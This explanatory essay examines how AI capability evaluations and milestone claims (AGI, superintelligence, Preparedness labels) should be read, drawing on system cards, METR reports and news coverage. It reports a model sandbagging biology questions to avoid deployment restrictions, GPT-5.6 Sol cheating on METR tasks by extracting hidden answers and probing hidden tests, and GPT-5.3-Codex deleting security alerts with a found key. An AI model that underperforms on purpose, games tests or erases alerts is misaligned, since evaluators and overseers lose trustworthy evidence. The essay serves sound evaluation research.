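Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a capability estimate: tasks that are poor or too similar to each other, tests that don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, and random variation between attempts. A score can also mislead because the tester didn't get the model to perform as well as it could, because the model had access to the answers, or because it cheated.

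Random variation is the easiest of these to quantify, but even here a published interval can be too narrow. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that could browse the web and use a computer, gives intervals that reflect chance in repeated attempts at the same problems but do not fully reflect variation between problems. The method redraws at random from the attempts the model made. If a model fails a problem three times out of three, every redraw also contains three failures, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 per cent. Yet a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would fail three times running in about one case in 16.

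Capture-the-flag challenges, for example, test only part of the ability they are meant to measure. The model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the attack paths follow a script. Success doesn't show that a model could plan a whole campaign, deceive people along the way and adapt when defenders respond.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra training and enough time. OpenAI describes its scores as lower bounds because better elicitation could raise them. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the product changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of after a long series of searches. On the affected questions it then scored below o3, an older model. Refusals also lower scores. One version of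 GPT-5.2 responded to 30 per cent of a set of questions on laboratory know-how with a refusal or only a safe partial answer, so OpenAI counts such replies as correct when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology and chemistry questions, and recorded the model's reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

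Contamination can make a model's score too high. OpenAI uses 108 questions to test whether models can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates was 42 per cent. The company had earlier published a score of 43 per cent for o3 with web access. After further work to remove contamination, o3 and every other model in the comparison scored below the scientists' median.

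The human baseline can also change between reports. OpenAI's July 2025 report compares models with a human average of 40 per cent on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. Its February 2026 report describes the questions in the same way, but the baseline is the median score of domain experts, 22.1 per cent. The scoring may also have changed. A model's score of 30 per cent would be below the first baseline and above the second, so a reader who saw only that score could not tell whether the model had done better or worse than people.

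An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for random error, not for weak elicitation, contamination or a badly chosen test, so a narrow interval can still be centred on the wrong value.

### Three labels for one result

There are three simple rules for comparing a range with a threshold. Under the first, the level counts as reached if the best single estimate is above the threshold. Under the second, it counts as reached only if the lower bound is above the threshold. Under the third, it counts as possibly reached if the upper bound is above the threshold. The table applies these rules to Mythos Preview with two illustrative thresholds.

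| Rule | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (about 22 hours) | Reached | Not reached |
| Lower bound (8.5 hours) | Reached | Not shown |
| Upper bound (55 hours) | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

The 22 hours is the geometric midpoint of the interval, used here in place of a published estimate. A threshold of 8 hours lies below the whole interval, so the evidence supports "reached". A threshold of 40 hours lies inside it, so the evidence doesn't show whether the model has reached the level. Using only the 22-hour estimate would give "not reached" for the 40-hour threshold, which sounds like a finding that the model fell short.

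When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The interval's lower bound of 8.5 hours is within the range the tasks can measure, but its upper bound of 55 hours is far outside it, so 55 hours is not a reliable ceiling. METR could not use these tasks to rule out a threshold of 60 hours, even though it lies above the interval.

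A small error could also change the verdict at 8 hours. If a flaw in the analysis had inflated the lower bound by 7 per cent, the correct lower bound would be below 8 hours. In March, before publishing this result, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had affected the estimates for some models by more than 7 per cent.

Other evidence can help, but it needs the same scrutiny. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates the model's horizon at 87 hours by extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours. It also infers a horizon of at least 40 hours from Anthropic's report that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to support that inference, because a model with only a one-in-four chance on each would complete at least two of them about 16 per cent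 of the time.

### Which bound to use

The choice between the bounds depends on which mistake would cost more. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a system has reached a dangerous level. Let $C$ be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary and $D$ the cost of leaving a real danger unmanaged. Going without safeguards costs $pD$ on average, and applying them needlessly costs $(1-p)C$. Safeguards are worth having when

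$$p > \frac{C}{C + D}$$

If an unmanaged danger would do 19 times as much harm as needless safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of the danger exceeds 5 per cent. A precaution may therefore be based on the upper bound of the estimate.

Believing a claim of achievement too soon usually does more harm than believing it too late. An employer who dismisses staff because a system is "human-level" cannot easily hire them back, while one who waits for better evidence loses a few months' savings. If a false claim does 19 times as much harm as a late one, the claim should be made only when the probability that it is true exceeds 95 per cent. A claim should therefore be based on the lower bound of the estimate. A test result that is far too weak to support an announcement can still justify safeguards. The best estimate suits purposes for which overestimating and underestimating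 do about equal harm, such as plotting a trend.

Using the two bounds also gives developers a reason to run more and better tests, because a narrower interval makes it easier to claim a milestone or avoid safeguards. Under the best-estimate rule, a sloppy test can serve them just as well as a careful one.

Publishing the range first helps readers apply their own threshold. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, METR put the model's time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and gave the point estimate, 162 minutes, in brackets. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Even the top of the range is under six hours, so that judgement does not seem to depend on where in the range the true value lies.

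### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests checked.

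METR normally marks such runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon with two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% interval | 8 hours, by the lower bound | 40 hours, by the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not shown | Not reached |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Reached | Reached |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cannot say | Reached |

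Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the first rule. Under the last rule, Sol can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. The model and its recorded behaviour are the same in all three rows.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tester discards those runs, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below the 50 per cent that defines the horizon. When METR discarded such runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

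None of the scoring rules is right in every case, because a model that cheats may or may not have the ability being tested. OpenAI saw both cases when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex in its cyber range, a set of simulated networks for the model to attack. In one scenario, the model set off too many alerts, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts. After the testers closed that loophole, it failed the scenario. In another, it recovered a password from system logs instead of finding a flaw in the encryption as intended. After the testers closed that loophole, it found the flaw. Repairing the test and running it again is therefore much better than choosing a scoring rule, though it takes time and may reveal another loophole.

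How to count a run in which the model cheated also depends on the label's purpose. A model that cheats on a programming task has not shown that it can do the programming, so the run should not count as a success if the label is meant to claim an achievement. If the label is meant to guide cybersecurity precautions, breaking into the scoring system is relevant evidence, since a real attacker can also use unintended routes.

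METR considered none of its three figures robust, and an upper bound of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, was too high to rule anything out. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. But those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

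### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Several AI developers have safety frameworks, policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a named level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three fields. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

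| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
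| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

People have different roles in these thresholds. The biology thresholds depend on how much more a novice or an expert can do with the model than without it. In self-improvement, the model has to equal an engineer's contribution. The cybersecurity thresholds specify how well defended the targets are and don't compare the model with a human attacker.

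#### A precaution in biology

In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Direct evidence would require an experiment comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. Most of the published tests instead compared the model's own answers with those of experts.

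The results were mixed. On obscure questions about laboratory work, the model outscored 80 per cent of the scientists tested but scored below the experts' consensus answers. It answered four of ten very difficult questions that required searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with the model. They thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

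OpenAI changed the label without relying on any single result, because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and, by its reasoning, a model could cross it through a series of small improvements that each looked unimportant. Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without extensive safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

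SecureBio's staff tested a version of the model without the usual refusals, so the assessment was partly external. Other outsiders cannot repeat much of it because several question sets are unpublished, and publishing them would contaminate the tests.

#### Canary tests in cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High label in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex. Three months earlier, it had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High and predicted that a model would soon reach that level. OpenAI now used three "canary thresholds", one each for capture-the-flag challenges, attacks on web applications and the cyber range. A model must pass all three to be High, but passing them does not prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

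The change was largest in the cyber range, where the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81 per cent of the time, so a pass is little evidence that a model can complete a scenario reliably. The score is a reason to take precautions, but it isn't enough to support a claim of skill.

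The security company Irregular ran its own tests, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and performed much like GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not rated High. The comparison is imperfect because the older models ran in different software, but it suggests that OpenAI's rating rose more than the model's ability did. Irregular described High as a "conservative deployment posture", which is a fair description because OpenAI had not shown that the model reached that level.

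#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's label for GPT-6 Astra changed as evidence came in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and gave no scores. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and suggested only that Astra might meet the threshold.

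By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it did. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reasons. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

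This is much stronger evidence than a passed canary test, because the model did the kind of thing the threshold describes. But the threshold requires success in "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, plus the V8 flaws. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that these examples are representative. The company was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaws exist but not how much help Astra had in finding them.

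OpenAI makes the final decision on any of these labels. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes much the same arrangement, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

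### Objections to precautionary labels

One objection to precautionary labels is that they overstate what a model can do. "High capability" sounds like a test result, and headlines rarely have room to add that the company has no definitive evidence. The developer may even benefit if customers take the warning as proof that the model is powerful. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, defends the practice and praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence. This is a sound defence of the safeguards, but it doesn't require the same label for suspected and demonstrated abilities. The label "High not ruled out" would trigger the same safeguards without implying that the ability had been demonstrated.

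A label can also stop distinguishing between models if every new one receives it. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 in August 2025 as for ChatGPT Agent, and by the following February it was applying the biology label to GPT-5.3-Codex mainly because earlier models had it. This problem now affects Critical, the highest level. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released a cheaper Critical model in October to all Plus, Pro and Enterprise users, and suggested using it to enter invoices into accounting software. The framework has no higher level for a model that is much more capable than Terra.

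The reply is that the label describes what a model could do without safeguards, and Terra keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. A dangerous model needs the label whether it is cheap or expensive. That is a good reason to keep applying the label, but readers who want to compare models will need the scores and ranges behind it. The developer should also state what evidence would justify removing a precautionary label. Otherwise the label can stay indefinitely without anyone finding out whether it was correct.

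Others think that labels come too late. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, worries that high thresholds postpone action on anything not "yet" dangerous enough until there is no time left. The 2025 framework dropped its predecessor's two lower levels, Low and Medium, so it no longer has a label for capabilities approaching High. Evidence also takes time to gather. OpenAI took 25 days to move Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets". The new label did not change Astra's abilities, and a company that had waited for it would have spent those days without the stricter controls.

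Precautionary labels are an answer to this objection, and so are forecasts such as the one OpenAI made before its first High label in cybersecurity. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company has since gone further, proposing that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is easier to track continuously than the ability to make a weapon, so it could give earlier warning. But it does not measure any particular danger, and someone would still have to decide which values require which safeguards.

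Acting early also has drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security research. These drawbacks are the $C$ in the calculation above. They justify waiting only if the possible harm is not much larger, and the framework's levels apply only to harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

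A precautionary label is useful only if the safeguards it calls for exist. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the July 2025 release, complains that OpenAI did not make clear whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Better capability tests cannot provide the missing evidence, which is about the company's security. An outside inspector would need access to the controls as well as the model.

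## Announcing a milestone and checking the announcement

When OpenAI labelled GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, it had a written threshold and described the tests behind its decision. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, suggested, without giving a threshold or a test, that the same model might be AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI had arrived around this time, perhaps with this model. He stressed Astra's ability to control a user's computer, which lets it fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than a person.

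Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that one of three models, the previous one, Astra or the next, would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, which never came. AGI Society quotes a firmer line, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and links it to this interview, but the transcript does not contain it.

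Brockman's claim is mostly a forecast about opinion, so a survey could refute it, but no test of Astra could. In the October poll of 103 researchers, fewer than a quarter thought AGI already existed, so his forecast had not yet come true among that small group.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer* reports that he congratulated OpenAI on X on 6 September and wrote, "AGI has arrived." He did not define AGI. According to The Free Press Journal, he also credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra and said 400,000 more processors were coming.

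Huang had announced AGI in March, before Astra existed. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls a very unusual measure of AGI. Huang replied that AGI had been achieved. TechSpot reports that he did not think such an AI could run Nvidia, and that on a later earnings call he called the milestone senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. But an intelligence limited to certain tasks isn't general. And if AGI arrived in March, Astra can't be the model that first achieved it, unless the meaning of AGI changed in between.

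Both men gain if people believe them, because Brockman's company, OpenAI, sells Astra and Huang's sells the chips it runs on. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that other people have checked. On the day of Huang's post, however, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

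### The case that human-level AI is here

The best argument that human-level AI has arrived predates Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argue that critics ask more of machines than of people. Nobody has mastered every field or avoids all mistakes, yet people readily credit each other with general intelligence based on what they say and do. If the standard is broad competence with reasonable depth in many fields, Chen and colleagues think current language models meet it.

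Astra weakens an obvious reply from February, that the models' competence might be skill stored from the vast amount of text they had absorbed, in Chollet's sense, rather than an ability to deal with new things. It learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the human baseline on almost every level, at least with OpenAI's own memory software. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledged that it was wrong.

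ARC Prize still says that it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. A person learning to manage a difficult client, for example, can't start over and may never find out whether she succeeded. Astra's result is strong evidence about only one of the ways of learning that the definition covers.

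AGI Society examined how Astra would do on tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. These include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the robot student test, in which a machine takes a university degree. Nobody has directly tested Astra on many of the abilities involved, so those abilities can't be counted as successes or failures. The comparison mainly shows how much of the claim rests on extrapolation.

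In the published scores, Astra completed 41.4 per cent of AutomationBench, a test of business tasks with many steps, and 72.6 per cent of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Without human scores on the same tasks, these apparent failures don't show that Astra is worse than people. An office worker might not complete 41 per cent of AutomationBench.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. He is probably right, because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. How much such a failure matters depends on how the definition of AGI combines abilities. If AGI has to match people at everything, one such failure is enough to show that Astra doesn't qualify. It would count for little under Chen and colleagues' standard, since adults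 also fail at things that children or calculators do easily.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected more generally. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. She does not accept that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The same argument applies to anyone who is sure that Astra is not AGI.

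Gary Marcus avoided this problem by answering Huang with the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had written down for their bet before Astra came out. Those tasks set out what Astra would have to do, whereas Walsh's hat is at risk only if someone searches for the failure and reports finding none.

Stratechery's interviewer and Brockman disagreed about learning. The interviewer suggested that AGI might need a model that keeps learning after its training, and wondered whether a model that writes things down already qualifies. Brockman thought the mechanism was a detail, provided the system can learn from its user and adapt. This is reasonable, since an employee who relies on notes can still do the job, but the notes have to be good enough. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did much worse when it had only its notes than when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning, so for this model notes were not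 yet a full substitute for memory, even within a single game.

OpenAI's own plans are also evidence against the claim, at least by the definition in its charter. In the week of the AGI remarks, the company was still aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it needs until then, its 2026 systems cannot yet do at least one valuable job unaided, and it is a job the company knows well. The charter says "most" economically valuable work, so one exception does not disprove the claim. But anyone who says the charter's threshold has been crossed should be able to name the jobs these systems can already do.

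### "Superintelligence" and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians can use these points to derive how the prime numbers are distributed. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, responded that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity", according to NDTV (2026).

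Two separate claims need checking here: that the proof is correct, and that it shows superintelligence. Outsiders have checked the first unusually well. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions:

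1. Is the hypothesis stated correctly? Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not something that merely looks like it? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
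4. Is the proof valid? Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported version.

The third question matters because Lean will certify a correct proof even if it proves the wrong theorem. On the fourth, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert export so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

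A few repeat checks were still running on 22 November, including another run of Lean's official checker, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The completed checks had found no errors. Alpöge's library also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, but does not automatically extend to wider families.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers 1 million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge was eligible, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Forshaw (2026) writes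 in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the result has raised "difficult questions", including what a proof is for. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was excited by the result but noted that no person yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

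#### From a theorem to a level of intelligence

A proof checker cannot measure how much of the work was Claude's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* summarises Alpöge's account. He says he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then, he says, "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he has not mastered. The account is credible, and modest given the importance of the proof. But Alpöge works for Claude's developer, the account was published in the week of the company's stock market debut, and it concerns an internal version of Claude that outsiders cannot use.

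People can dispute who deserves credit for a proof even when they agree that it is correct. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on it with Alpöge, said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route they were following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others accused the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which it strongly denies. If a system had help with the central idea, the proof is weaker evidence of what the system can do by itself, even though the theorem is still true.

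Suppose, though, that Claude did nearly all of the hard part. Then, with one expert steering, it did better on this problem than the generations of mathematicians who had failed to solve it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of human thinking. Even then, one theorem is not enough to support that claim. As with the Erdős problems, a count of failed attempts would help show how general the ability is. In August, Anthropic had not expected Claude's methods to lead to a proof, which suggests that its own staff could not predict where the ability would extend.

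Musk's claim is much broader than Yates's because it covers nearly all cognitive work. In reply, Yann LeCun called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." He wrote that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also said that robots could not match an eight-year-old.

His critics answered that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers and drive better than people. The first point is fair, since the 20 hours leave out everything a teenager has already learned about objects, roads and other people's intentions. The second point is about driving well in particular places, while his argument was about driving anywhere.

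A better objection is that Claude does not drive cars, so LeCun was comparing a mathematician's assistant with other companies' vehicles. His examples still count against Musk's wording, because a system that exceeded people in nearly all cognitive work should be able to design a program that learns to drive, and nobody has shown Claude doing that. If superintelligence covers only desk work, the examples are much weaker, but Musk would still need evidence from many fields besides number theory, including law, management and teaching.

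### Milestones that developers score themselves

Anyone with enough computing power can check a Lean proof. Other announcements depend on records that only the developer has.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike the AGI claims of the same week, this claim has a definition that specifies a kind of task and a person to compare the system with. But OpenAI itself wrote the definition, made the measurements and declared the result.

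Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, but a manager who hears that an "intern" can handle several days' work will probably imagine leaving the intern alone with it. To judge the claim, an outsider would need the list of tasks, the failures as well as the successes, and a record of what people did in each intervention, because supplying a missing idea contributes more to the research than correcting a typing error.

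In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported a share of work instead of a threshold. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The work remains under human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to rate who led which work.

The disclosure helps, but if newer models tend to describe AI contributions more generously than older ones did, the share will rise even when nothing else changes. Giving human raters a random sample of the same work, without telling them which month each piece came from, would reveal this drift.

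A share also depends on what the raters count. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pieces of work and an AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 take an hour each and the other 74 take ten hours each, the AI leads 26 per cent of the pieces but only 3.4 per cent of the hours. Both figures are correct, but they would give readers very different impressions. The trend is more informative than the level, provided that the unit and the raters stay the same. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone, so something substantial probably changed at Anthropic. The percentage does not measure how close the company is to research without people.

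### What depends on a declaration

For several years, declaring AGI could have had large financial consequences. Under Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft's licences excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had been achieved. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

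The companies rewrote the clause on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration, according to the joint announcement quoted by TechRadar. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's models until 2032, and that access now included any models that reached AGI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The new terms also limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared.

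The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer end its payments by announcing success. But the judgement was still difficult, because the panel's members would have had to apply the contract's definition to a real system, with billions of dollars depending on their decision. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from 2026, puts OpenAI's payments at 20 per cent of revenue, or 2 billion dollars to Microsoft for every 10 billion of revenue under the agreement.

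On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process were still unchanged. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares that statement with their next announcement, on 27 April. The companies then agreed that the payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and would be capped, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

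| Date | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to the resulting technology |
| From 28 October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | The revenue share; Microsoft's access to research methods |
| From 27 April 2026 | Nobody, for the payments | The payments no longer depend on AGI |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new wording the same way. The companies published only a summary of the contract, so a lesser term could still mention AGI, though the main payment terms do not.

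When Brockman spoke of the AGI era in September, he could therefore do so without starting a dispute with OpenAI's largest partner. Seven months earlier, people would have asked whether he was making a formal declaration. That may be one reason executives now use the term so casually, though this is only a guess. Investors seem indifferent to such statements. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains why "the market doesn't care", which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a declaration of AGI gives businesses nothing to act on.

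#### Governments and "superintelligence"

Governments have started to use the more dramatic term "superintelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company can set up all of these without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent. The term serves as a title for these commitments, none of which depends on a test result.

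A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can discuss accidents and risks under either name, but they would have to agree on what "superintelligence" covers before they could base a treaty limit on it.

Legislators must be more exact, because a court may have to apply their wording. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains. Many people would call that AGI. The bill adds further conditions, including long periods of autonomous operation and the potential to escape human control. A system could meet the first condition and still be far below Bostrom's superintelligence, so a headline saying a company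 had built "superintelligence" under such a law could mislead most readers.

### Moving goalposts

People who doubt an announcement are often accused of moving the goalposts. The charge is that they said a machine would be intelligent when it could play chess, then when it could hold a conversation, then when it could learn a new game, adding a new requirement each time a machine met the old one.

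Sometimes the new requirement corrects a mistake. A test is bad if a system can pass it without the ability it was meant to measure, and the critic should be able to show how. ELIZA convinced nearly a quarter of the judges in a five-minute Turing test that it was human, which is a good reason to want longer conversations and better judges. OpenAI corrected a test behind one of its own claims when it rebuilt ExploitBench with newer software flaws. Astra also did well on the new version, which strengthened the claim.

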